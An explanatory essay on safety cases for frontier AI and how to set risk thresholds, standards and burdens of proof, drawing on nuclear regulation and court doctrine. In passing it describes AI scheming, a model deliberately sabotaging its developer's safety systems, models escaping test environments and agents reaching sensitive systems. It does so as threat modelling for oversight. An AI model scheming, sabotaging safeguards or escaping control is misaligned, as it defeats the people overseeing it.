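# Standards and burdens of proof for AI safety cases, from training to release

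## What a safety case is and what it must prove

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and oil platforms. Since 2024, developers and governments have adopted the method for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or could act against its developers' intentions in ways that people fail to stop. In a safety case, the developer must explain why those risks are low enough to go ahead. The definition does not specify how convincing the explanation must be or what happens when it falls short.

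### Origins in British nuclear regulation

Safety cases grew out of a 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, in the north of England. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to that fire. Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) reports that the British nuclear industry began using safety cases for its designs after the accident, and that legislation made them compulsory in 1965. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still requires a plant's licence holder to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

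Early safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s Britain considered switching to an American reactor type that relied on computers for its emergency shutdown, and the engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. According to Rushby, the engineers then began to require an explicit argument showing how the evidence met the safety goals. AI developers have borrowed this kind of argument. In a safety case, the company chooses the evidence and has to explain why it is enough, whereas under a prescriptive rule the regulator chooses the tests and the company shows that it ran them.

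Safety cases are widely used, but it is hard to establish whether they make anything safer. Britain extended their use to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, and Rushby writes that reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade. But there was no comparison group, and much else about the industry may have changed. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, found little empirical evidence about the benefits of safety cases, though they noted that hardly any safety method has been properly tested in this way.

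### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and full description of how safety cases would work for AI. It divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketches each part for an imaginary model.

The scope specifies which model the case covers, with which safeguards, who can use it and for how long. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The case expires once the model's improvement exceeds a stated buffer, and the developer must then write a new case. The buffer allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training.

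The objectives define "safe enough." In the sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Early cases may have to use cruder objectives, such as staying below a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards or a fuller safety case). Both kinds of objective concern outcomes, whereas "We ran the best available tests" describes a process and leaves open whether the model is safe.

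The arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports those claims. This evidence can include test results, expert judgements, mathematical proofs and records of company procedures.

Google DeepMind has published a real example for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed it from outside the company. Reduced to its skeleton, it runs like this:

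- Claim: the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.
  - Sub-claim A: to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation. Evidence: published research and DeepMind's own analysis of threats.
  - Sub-claim B: this model lacks at least one of the two. Evidence: its results on test tasks that stand in for the real abilities.

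If A and B are both true, the claim follows. The test results are evidence only for B. Without A, they would show that the model did badly on some tasks, but not how that relates to severe harm. A reviewer therefore needs to check both that the sub-claims imply the claim and that the evidence supports each sub-claim.

The same example shows the problems caused by vague scope and objectives. Barrett and colleagues found no definition of "severe harm" in the case and had to supply their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", which might mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Evidence that is ample for a small team's experiments could be far too weak for a model with access to the code behind Search or Android. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether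 DeepMind had used the case to make any decisions or had written it as a research exercise.

### Kinds of safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments open to an AI developer into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it. In a control argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause one given the safeguards around it, such as monitoring. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. In a deference argument, meant for a time when AI systems have become too complex for people to assess, the developer relies on credible AI advisers to vouch for the system.

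Arguments from inability, control and trustworthiness require a developer to prove quite different things. To show inability, testers work out how the model or its users might cause a disaster, design tasks that anyone following those plans would have to master, and show that the model fails them even after being trained on those tasks. The weakness of this argument is that testers must be roughly as good at finding dangerous plans as the people who would carry them out. To show control, the developer assumes that the model or a user is trying as hard as possible to get past the safeguards, and shows that the attempt fails. Trustworthiness is harder still to show, because a model that behaves well under test might be waiting for a better opportunity, or might misbehave only on rare inputs that no tester tried.

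Inability arguments also work only for a limited time. In 2024 AISI, the British government's AI safety body (now the AI Security Institute), judged that capability tests were enough to address risks such as irreversible loss of human control, because the models of the day lacked the necessary abilities. Buhl and colleagues expected such tests to stop being enough as models improved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, includes alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring, which suggests that the shift to other arguments is well under way. A developer would cite these measures to show that a model is under control or can be trusted, not that it is too weak to do harm.

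### Three questions that people run together

No safety case is a mathematical proof. Rushby notes that engineers cannot test every path through software of even moderate size, so the best argument gives strong support but leaves some doubt. Someone must then decide what to do about that doubt, which involves three separate questions.

A risk threshold is the level of risk deemed acceptable. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the American nuclear regulator's rule that a reactor design must keep the expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. AI has no threshold as settled as this. Clymer and colleagues offer 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during the period a safety case covers. One example they give of a catastrophe is thousands of deaths. If that period is a year, their figure is ten thousand times as permissive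 as the one in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Both figures are only illustrations, but such a wide gap suggests there was little agreement to draw on.

The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be that the risk is below the threshold. A sensible standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and to persuade, and whoever bears it loses if the matter stays in doubt.

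Two people can agree about the acceptable risk and the evidence but disagree about whether to release a model, because they require different levels of confidence. Suppose Ana and Ben sit on the board of an AI company. They agree that the company may release its new model only if the chance of a catastrophe over the next year is below 0.1%. After reading the same safety case, each puts the probability that the model meets that threshold at 80%. Ben votes to release because more likely than not is good enough for him. Ana votes against because she wants to be 95% sure.

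Suppose Ana now persuades Ben that 95% is the right figure. They can still disagree about who must meet it. Ana thinks the company must show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit, so at 80% it has failed. Ben thinks anyone who wants to block the release must show with 95% confidence that the risk is not below the limit, and at 20% they have fallen much further short. With a standard this high, whichever side bears the burden loses every case between 5% and 95%. For a new technology with immature tests, most cases could well fall in that range.

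A statistician might treat the threshold and the standard of proof as one question by averaging over the possible risks. Suppose Ana and Ben's 80% means an 80% chance that the risk is 0.01%, with a 20% chance that it is 2%. The average is 0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 0.41%, four times their limit. Judged on the average, the model fails, even though its risk is probably under the limit. This is a reasonable way to decide, and it shows that "probably safe" is not much assurance when the bad possibility is very bad. But almost all of the 0.41% comes from the 20% and the 2%, the two numbers the board knows least about. The directors would still have to say how good the evidence for those numbers must be, and what happens if nobody can supply it.

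Buhl and colleagues leave room for all three answers. They put the threshold in the objectives and have the developer state how confident it is in each claim, so that readers can compare that confidence with whatever standard applies. On the burden of proof, they presume a system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing case that it is safe. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends holding a government-style central project strictly to this presumption, but concedes that watertight cases for very advanced models may be impossible to write before training. If they are, the presumption, taken literally, would stop the project before it trained those models.

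Legislators have also begun to treat these questions separately. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of defined risk thresholds and the lack of safety evidence before release as separate gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, and filling one would not fill the other.

### Four decisions

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises much of the early work on AI safety cases for dealing only with deployment. A developer makes four decisions that call for proof of safety, and they differ in what they permit and how easy they are to reverse.

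One is a finding about whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Developers need this finding because they discover a model's abilities after training instead of designing them in advance, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. If the model is below the threshold, the company can carry on with lighter safeguards. The company can formally reverse the finding when new evidence arrives, but it may not be able to undo what people did in the meantime because they relied on it. The finding may also be applied to models that weren't tested. Barrett and colleagues note that when a Gemini model stays below DeepMind's alert level, the company assumes the same of models it develops before the next regular round of tests.

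Another decision is whether to start or continue training, and so make the model more capable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward for success at tasks) should continue only if it has structured safety documentation, though it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Training is fairly easy to halt. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI announced a pause in training its newest models at about the same time, after reports of AI agents reaching sensitive systems and behaving unexpectedly. A company can also return to an earlier saved copy of a model, but it cannot undo anything the model did outside its test environment during training.

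Internal deployment means use of a model inside the company that built it, including for the company's own research, whether or not outsiders also have access. Management can switch the model off within hours, but its work remains in code, experiments and perhaps the next model. Barrett and colleagues describe how a model in use today could weaken a developer's safety systems, through deliberate sabotage or because staff rely on it too much, and leave weaknesses that a more capable successor could exploit. The developer would have to find these weaknesses before it could fix them.

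External release gives outside users access to the model, and the most important part of the decision is the form of release. A company that offers access through its own servers can restrict or withdraw it later, though this doesn't undo harm already done. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't do this, since anyone can keep a copy and alter it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap from the general lack of evidence before release. Because the developer can't reverse the decision, a safety case for publishing weights has to hold for every later use of every copy.

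## Setting the standard of proof from the costs of error

Ana and Ben, the directors who disagreed about whether 80% confidence was enough to release a model, could make progress by working out how bad each kind of mistake would be. In a wrongful clearance, the company goes ahead with a model it wrongly thinks is safe. In a wrongful hold, the company stops or delays a safe model. On the same evidence, a board that asks for more certainty will make fewer wrongful clearances and more wrongful holds. How much certainty it should ask for depends on how bad a wrongful clearance is compared with a wrongful hold.

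### The formula

Let P be the probability, on all the evidence, that the system is safe, meaning that its risk is below the risk threshold. The board has two expected costs to compare:

- Clearing is a mistake only if the system is unsafe, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × the cost of a wrongful clearance.
- Holding is a mistake only if the system is safe, so its expected cost is P × the cost of a wrongful hold.

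The board should clear the system when clearing has the lower expected cost. Dividing both sides by the cost of a wrongful hold gives the condition (1 − P) × r < P, where r is the cost ratio: the cost of a wrongful clearance divided by the cost of a wrongful hold. Solving for P gives the standard of proof:

P > r / (r + 1)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, r is 1 and the board needs P above 0.50. If a wrongful clearance is four times as bad as a wrongful delay, the board needs P above 0.80. Ben's "more likely than not" makes sense only if he thinks a wrongful clearance is just as bad as a wrongful delay, and Ana's 95% makes sense if she thinks it is 19 times as bad. They may have been disagreeing about how bad each mistake is without noticing.

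The costs in the formula are differences between allowing a step and forbidding it. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, counts them this way for licensing decisions. Even a harmful activity usually brings someone a benefit, which offsets part of the harm. If a step would bring a benefit B, and an unsafe system would do harm H, then a wrongful clearance costs H − B and a wrongful hold costs B. The formula therefore favors going ahead if the chance that the system is unsafe is less than B / H. If the step is worth $1 million and an unsafe system would do $200 million of harm, the board can accept up to a 1-in-200 chance that the system is unsafe.

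A strict standard is justified by a large ratio between the two costs, not by high stakes alone. Multiplying both costs by ten leaves r unchanged. Kaplow uses this point against the usual explanation for the strict standard in criminal trials, that so much is at stake. A great deal is also at stake when a court acquits a murderer.

### The legal ladder

American courts use three main standards of proof, and the formula gives a rough rationale for each. In court, the plaintiff or prosecutor makes the claim in doubt, and acting on it means finding against the defendant. In a safety case, the claim is that the system is safe, and acting on it means going ahead. The public is therefore in the defendant's position, because it suffers if the decision-maker acts on a false claim.

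Preponderance of the evidence, the standard in ordinary civil suits, means more likely than not. Kaplow quotes Justice John Marshall Harlan's rationale: in a suit for money, a mistaken verdict for the defendant is generally no more serious than one for the plaintiff. Treating the two errors as equally serious gives a cost ratio of 1:1 and a probability threshold of 0.50.

Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard, which courts use for matters such as fraud and deportation. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court required it before a state could commit someone indefinitely to a mental hospital. The Texas Supreme Court had held that a preponderance was enough. The justices disagreed because a mistake could injure the patient far more than it could harm the state, so the two should not share the risk of error equally. They did not say how much greater the injury would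 be. Kaplow mentions that some people loosely associate this standard with 75%, which implies a ratio of 3:1 between the harms of the two kinds of error.

Criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The leading U.S. Supreme Court case is *In re Winship* (1970), about a 12-year-old boy whom a New York judge had found to have stolen $112. The judge relied on a preponderance of the evidence and conceded that the proof might not meet the criminal standard. The boy could have spent six years in a training school. The Supreme Court reversed the decision and held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up the crime, for children as well as adults. Justice Harlan's separate opinion bases the standard on the value judgement that convicting the innocent is far worse than freeing the guilty. The eighteenth-century English jurist William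 Blackstone wrote that it is better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is a probability of guilt of 10/11, or about 0.91. Dhami et al. report a similar conventional figure of 0.9.

Addington had asked for the criminal standard, and two of the Court's reasons for refusing fit the formula well. Doctors, family and friends would keep watching a patient, so someone could correct a mistaken commitment. A seriously ill person who goes without treatment also suffers. Both points narrow the gap between the harms of the two errors, which lowers the standard.

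The Court also argued that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was both ill and dangerous. This argument does not fit the formula, in which the difficulty of proving something has no effect on how much proof the decision-maker needs. If r is 10 and no available evidence can raise P above 0.80, the right course is never to act. Someone who finds that result intolerable has probably underestimated the cost of not acting.

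The same problem arises in American courts, which use statistical tools before trial to label some defendants as a high risk for violence. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, considers a population in which 3% of defendants would be rearrested for a violent crime. For the label to be right even half the time, a tool must be 32 times as likely to apply it to those defendants as to the rest. The ratio for existing tools seems to be about two to six, which would make the label right at most about one time in six. The labels still influence decisions to detain people, and American law has no agreed probability of future crime that justifies detention.

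### Why courts avoid numbers

Judges accept Blackstone's ratio but refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), the trial judge had placed reasonable doubt at about 7.5 on a scale from zero to ten. The Nevada Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because jurors might have thought that a 75% chance of guilt was enough. It called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and warned that any number might lower the prosecution's burden. In *Commonwealth v. Sullivan* (1985), the Massachusetts Appeals Court reversed a murder conviction because the judge had tried to quantify reasonable doubt for a jury on its fourth day of deliberation.

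There are respectable reasons for this reluctance. Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's remark that nobody has found a way to measure how strongly a person believes something. The *Winship* majority worried that criminal law would lose its moral force if people were unsure whether the courts were condemning innocent men. By publishing a standard of 91%, the courts would openly admit that they expect to convict some innocent people.

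Defining a standard in words also has drawbacks. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite numerous studies in which lawyers and laypeople understood "reasonable doubt" very differently, so two defendants with the same evidence against them may get opposite verdicts. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a research review in *Psychological Science*, compared verbal and numerical definitions of all three standards. Jurors given numerical definitions found for the plaintiff less often as the standard became stricter, as intended. Purely verbal definitions did not have that effect.

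A safety board has less reason than a court to avoid numbers. It makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, and has staff who can estimate probabilities and later check how accurate they were. It also can't really avoid having a cutoff. Kaplow makes this argument about lawsuits. If an impeccable expert put the chance of negligence at one in a million, a judge would dismiss the case, and at 99.9999% the judge would let it proceed, so the decision must change somewhere in between. If a board doesn't name its cutoff, nobody can check whether the cutoff is sensible or whether it moved when a launch date was close.

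### An illustrative set of standards

The developer of a hypothetical model faces five decisions, each with its own cost ratio. The ratios below are illustrative and do not come from any company's framework.

| Decision | Cost ratio | Standard of proof | Largest acceptable chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training | 4:1 | 0.80 | 1 in 5 |
| Internal deployment | 19:1 | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |
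| Release to trusted users | 49:1 | 0.98 | 1 in 50 |
| General release | 199:1 | 0.995 | 1 in 200 |
| Open weights | 999:1 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |

Much of the rise comes from the model's greater exposure. During training, the model should have contact only with its test environment and a few engineers. Once it is deployed inside the company, it can reach real code and employees. After general release, anyone who wants to misuse it can try, and there are many more chances for something to go wrong.

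Reversibility accounts for the jump between general release and open weights. Suppose a company that serves the model from its own computers could detect trouble and withdraw access in time to prevent four-fifths of the harm. If it had published the weights, it could prevent none, so wrongly clearing the model would result in five times as much harm. Five times 199 is 995, close to the 999 in the table.

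Severity depends on what the model can do. If the next version could give real help with a biological weapon, the ratio for every decision would go up, even if the same people used it. Kaplow compares this to driving tests, where an examiner should be much surer about someone who wants to drive trucks full of hazardous chemicals than about someone who wants an ordinary licence.

The standard of proof falls as the value of what the company delays rises. A hold usually lasts only until the evidence improves, so the loss is only that of a delay. This loss may be small for a chatbot slightly better than the last one, but it could be large for a model that doctors are waiting to use. If the value of prompt general release doubled and the harm stayed about the same, the ratio would fall from 199:1 to about 99:1, and the standard from 0.995 to 0.99. The acceptable chance that the model is unsafe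 would then double, from 0.5% to 1%.

Nobody can estimate P precisely enough to reliably tell 0.995 from 0.99. The numbers are still useful, because a director who wants the same standard for internal deployment and open weights has to explain why a mistake would be equally harmful in both cases.

### Why a confidence level does not limit the risk

In Ana and Ben's example, 80% confidence went with an average risk four times their limit. Asking for 95% does not remove the problem. Suppose a safety case justifies 95% confidence that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and the remaining 5% belongs to the possibility that it is 1 in 100. The mean risk is

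0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

or nearly 6 in 10,000. That is six times the figure in the headline claim, and 84% of it comes from the 5%. If the bad possibility were 1 in 10 instead, the mean would be about 51 in 10,000, and the developer could still truthfully report 95% confidence in the same claim. At the extreme, where catastrophe is certain if the claim is wrong, the mean is just over 5%. So the confidence level, taken alone, guarantees only that the yearly risk is no higher than about 1 in 20.

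The cost ratio has to reflect how likely a catastrophe is if the safety claim is false. Suppose 19:1 is right when that chance is 1 in 100. If the chance is instead 1 in 10, a wrongful clearance does ten times as much expected harm, so the ratio becomes 190:1 and the standard of proof rises from 0.95 to about 0.995.

A regulator could deal with the problem by limiting the mean risk directly, or by adding a requirement about the bad cases, such as 99.9% confidence that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. Together with 95% confidence that the chance is no more than 1 in 10,000, this would keep the mean below about 12 in 10,000 even if catastrophe were certain in the remaining 0.1% of cases. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) want thresholds to include margins of safety for this sort of uncertainty.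 Both remedies depend on estimates for rare and novel catastrophes, however, and Raman, Madkour and colleagues warn that these rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line.

### Kaplow's objection from behaviour

Kaplow's main argument in *Burden of Proof* is that courts should set the standard of proof by its effects on behavior, rather than by the probability that the defendant did it. A verdict can't undo the past acts that most trials concern, but it can affect what other people do later. A lower standard deters more people from doing harm, because they expect to be found liable more often. It also discourages some useful activity, as when doctors avoid high-risk patients because they fear a mistaken malpractice verdict. Kaplow would set the standard where the gain from a little more deterrence equals the loss from a little more of this chilling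 effect, and that point hardly depends on the probability that a particular defendant is guilty.

A stricter criminal standard of proof could, surprisingly, lead to more convictions of innocent people. If it weakens deterrence, there will be more crimes and more investigations, which will bring more innocent people under suspicion.

Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct as a different problem, so this argument, which would otherwise undercut the whole formula, does not apply to safety cases. A licensing authority for drivers or nuclear plants decides directly whether a possibly harmful activity will take place. To find the right cutoff, Kaplow multiplies three quantities for the harmful applicants: their number, the probability that each produces evidence of exactly the cutoff strength, and the net harm that a refusal avoids. The third quantity for harmless applicants is instead the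 benefit that a refusal would lose. The right cutoff is where the two products are equal. At that point, the odds that an applicant is harmless equal the net harm divided by the lost benefit. This is the cost ratio, so the method gives the same answer as the formula.

A safety case has much more in common with a licence application than with a trial, so the formula still applies despite the objection. But it is incomplete, because licensing standards also influence what people do before they apply. Strict drug approval discourages companies from developing dangerous drugs and some good ones, and Kaplow would count both effects. Something similar could happen with AI. A developer that expects a demanding standard at release may invest more in safety research. If no affordable amount of research could meet the standard, it may give up on release and use the model internally instead. A legislator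 setting the standard for a whole industry has to consider these effects, but a company's board ruling on one model can mostly ignore them.

### Standards at successive stages

*Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2013) argues that it could make sense to require stronger evidence to proceed to trial than to win there. A judge deciding whether to hold a trial should count what it will cost, but by the time of the verdict that money has already been spent. This challenges lawyers' common assumption that the standard of proof should rise as a lawsuit proceeds, from lowest for getting past a motion to dismiss, to higher for getting past summary judgment, to highest for winning at trial. Other considerations favor a rising standard, since the court has more information later in a case and so has less to gain by continuing. A mathematical follow-up, *Optimal Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2017),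 finds that the best rule for early stages is different in kind from the best rule for the final one.

The standards for the invented model rise at every step because each step exposes more people or is harder to undo. The early stages of a lawsuit mainly settle whether to spend more on finding out the truth, but an early step in AI development can cause harm directly, for instance if a model gets out of its test environment during training. An early step that was hard to reverse would therefore need a high standard too.

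Kaplow's account of how the stages affect one another is more directly useful. If later decision-makers let nearly everything through, the earlier ones should be stricter. Suppose that training a model costs $2 billion, that the finished model would bring $3 billion in benefits, and that it would do $300 billion of harm if it were unsafe. Suppose also that the company always releases what it trains, so deciding to train is the same as deciding to release. Before training, the net benefit is $1 billion, so the board can accept a 1-in-300 chance that the model will be unsafe. After training, the $2 billion has already been spent, so the benefit of releasing the model is the full $3 billion and the acceptable chance rises to 1 in 100. The standard of proof has fallen as the project advanced, as Kaplow said it might.

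The 0.80 standard for continuing training would be far too low for this company. It makes sense only if someone will later review the finished model and refuse to release it if the evidence is poor. But a strict standard for release does not automatically justify a loose one for training. Kaplow points out that when most cases will fail at a later stage, the money spent getting them there is largely wasted. A developer with little hope of meeting the release standard could spend billions on a model that it then cannot release.

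### Unbounded stakes

As the cost ratio grows, the standard approaches 1. If a wrongful clearance might end in human extinction, and the board puts no limit on how bad that would be, the formula seems to require certainty. No safety case can give certainty, so the board would have to refuse them all.

This reasoning leaves out the risks of holding a model back. A model that speeds up vaccine research might prevent a devastating pandemic, and a cautious company that stops may leave development to a careless one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is a if the board clears the model and b if the board holds it back, a catastrophe causes loss L, and holding the model back also gives up an ordinary benefit B. The board should clear the model if (a − b) × L is less than B. As L grows without limit, B stops mattering, and the board should clear the model only if doing so does not raise the overall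 chance of catastrophe. This test is demanding, but passing it does not require certainty. A developer could also abuse it by imagining a reckless competitor to justify a large b, so the board should ask for evidence for b as good as its evidence for a.

Very high standards can also be impossible to meet because the people who write and review safety cases make mistakes. With a cost ratio of a million to one, the board needs P above 0.999999. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the safety case contains a serious mistake that everyone has missed, as there may well be, P is unlikely to get much above 0.999. A standard of 0.999999 is then effectively a ban, and it would be more honest to call it one. Alternatively, the board could look for a smaller step with a lower ratio, such as release to fewer users with fewer permissions.

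### Proof paradoxes and thin evidence

Philosophers object on different grounds that a high probability does not always seem to amount to proof. In a well-known example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. The organiser picks a spectator at random and sues. The probability that this person did not pay is 0.501, which meets the "more likely than not" standard, yet hardly anyone thinks the organiser should win. Many people would still hesitate to rule for the organiser if 99% of the crowd had not paid.

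A safety board could face something similar. Suppose 999 of the last 1,000 models released did no serious harm. On that record alone, a new model would meet the 0.995 standard for general release before anyone had tested it. A common explanation of what is wrong in such cases is that the evidence is insensitive, meaning that the record would be the same if this model were dangerous.

The board can often answer this without any philosophy. The record is a good guide only if the new model resembles the old ones, and developers build new models mainly to do things the old ones could not, so P should be well below 0.999. This answer doesn't apply to a new model that is almost identical to its predecessors, but relying on the record seems reasonable in that case. Much of the discomfort in the rodeo example comes from blaming a person on the basis of other people's behaviour, and a board that clears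 or holds a model is not blaming anyone.

A claim with several parts raises another puzzle. If a plaintiff proves each of two independent points to a probability of 0.6, the chance that both are true is only 0.36, but under the usual rules the plaintiff can still win. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) avoids this paradox by replacing the 0.5 cutoff with a comparison of the probabilities of rival accounts. The plaintiff's account, at 0.36, is more probable than each of the alternatives: 0.24 that only the first point is true, 0.24 that only the second is, and 0.16 that neither is. This rule may suit a court choosing between two parties' stories, but it would be a bad one for a safety board, which has to consider every way the model could be unsafe. In this example, the alternatives have a combined probability of 0.64. The standard of proof has to apply to a safety case's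 overall claim, because two independent sub-claims at 0.95 each would yield only about 0.90 for a claim that depends on both.

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight. Two models might both have a P of 0.99, one after three days of testing and the other after six months. If the board had to make a final decision today, it should treat them alike. But another week of work could easily change the first estimate a lot, and would probably change the second very little. The weight of the evidence therefore matters more for deciding whether to wait than for deciding whether to raise the standard.

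### When to wait for more evidence

The board can also postpone the decision and run more tests. Kaplow's *Multistage Adjudication* says that, for licensing decisions, more investigation is worth its cost only to the extent that it might improve the decision. Oil companies, for example, take core samples only where they already have some reason to expect oil.

Suppose the invented model is up for general release, with a standard of 0.995, and P is 0.99. If a wrongful hold costs 1, a wrongful clearance costs 199. The expected cost is then 0.01 × 199 = 1.99 for clearing the model now and 0.99 for holding it for good. Now suppose that another month of testing would catch 90% of unsafe models and raise a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. The board would clear the model after a clean result, which would raise P to about 0.999, and hold it after an alarm, which would lower P to about 0.85. The remaining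 mistakes would have an expected cost of about 0.25, mostly from unsafe models that pass the tests, which is about 0.74 less than the cost of holding the model for good. If a wrongful hold means losing a year's use of the model, a month's delay costs about 0.08, so the tests are well worth running.

The same tests would not help the company decide whether to continue training, where the standard is 0.80. Even after an alarm, P would be about 0.85, so the company would continue whatever the result. It might still run the tests early for other reasons, such as finding faults while they are easy to fix.

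Kaplow recommends starting with the steps that yield the most information for their cost. A developer would begin with quick tests that could expose an obvious danger, and run expensive tests only on models that pass. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a precise version of this idea, called sequential testing. After each observation, the tester updates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are if the system is safe than if it is not. The tester accepts the system if the ratio rises above an upper limit, rejects it if the ratio falls below a lower one, and otherwise makes another observation, so the number of observations is not fixed in advance.

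The limits come from the error rates the tester will tolerate. For a 1% chance of accepting an unsafe system and a 5% chance of rejecting a safe one, the upper limit is about 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, and the lower limit is about 0.05 / 0.99, or roughly 1 in 20. A test with these limits takes fewer observations on average than a fixed-length test with the same error rates. For a safety board, there is then a middle range of probabilities in which the best decision is to keep testing. The range shrinks as tests become slower or more expensive, and when no further test is worth the time and money, only the single cutoff r / (r + 1) remains.

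Wald's method suits AI less well than it suits the inspection of identical goods. In its basic form, it requires each observation to add independent information, but a test that cannot detect a dangerous ability will still miss it after a hundred more runs. The tester also has to fix the limits beforehand, so a developer that keeps testing until the results look good enough is not following the method, and its results deserve less trust. Testing also takes time, and who bears the burden of proof determines whether the model is on hold or in use in the meantime.

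## Deciding who bears the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines whether a model is held back or goes ahead while its safety is in doubt. It combines two duties, producing evidence and persuading, which a rule can assign to different people.

### Producing evidence and persuading

The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the matter is still unsettled after all the evidence is in.

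In *Schaffer v. Weast*, the burden of persuasion alone decided the result. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, thought a Maryland school district's plan for his education was inadequate, so they sent him to a private school and asked the district to pay. The hearing judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2005), writing for the Supreme Court, put the burden back on the parents because they were the party seeking relief.

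O'Connor thought that very few cases would be so evenly balanced. That is plausible when the standard of proof is "more likely than not", but neither side can meet a 95% standard in many more cases. Ana required the company to show a 95% chance that the model was safe, while Ben required objectors to show a 95% chance that it was dangerous. Under the cost formula, if a wrongful clearance is 19 times as bad as a wrongful hold, the board should clear the model only when it is more than 95% likely to be safe. Requiring objectors to show at least a 5% chance of danger would set the same threshold. Ben's version is wrong because it moves the burden but keeps the 95%, which treats a wrongful hold as 19 times as bad as a wrongful clearance.

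The standard of proof therefore already includes the burden of persuasion, and Hay and Spier (1997) treat it this way in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*. The burden of production is a separate choice. Hay and Spier imagine a lawsuit in which both sides hold a perfectly reliable record of what happened, and everyone expects the court to rule for the plaintiff if nobody produces it. If the defendant stays silent, the court can infer that the record is damning, whether the standard of proof is 1% or 99%. If a developer reports no result from a cheap, well-known test for dangerous abilities, a board could infer that the result was bad, but with less confidence, because the developer may not have run the test.

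Under a presumption, a court treats one fact as true once a party has proved another, usually easier, fact. In American federal civil cases, the U.S. Code's *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (1975) requires the party that a presumption disfavours to produce evidence against it, but does not shift the burden of persuasion. Under *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* in the Idaho Rules of Evidence, the court must treat the presumed fact as proved unless that party produces enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that the fact is false.

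A regulator could presume that any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power is dangerous. Under a presumption of the federal kind, a developer with respectable test results would have met its duty, and the regulator would still have to persuade the decision-maker. Buhl and colleagues favour presuming that a system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing case that it is safe. That presumption is much heavier because the developer must also persuade the decision-maker. People may call both rules "presumed dangerous", so anyone drafting one should specify which they mean.

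### Grounds for assigning the burden

An American textbook, Understanding Evidence's *Allocation of Burdens* (2018), gives three main grounds for assigning burdens: policy, possession of the evidence, and probabilities.

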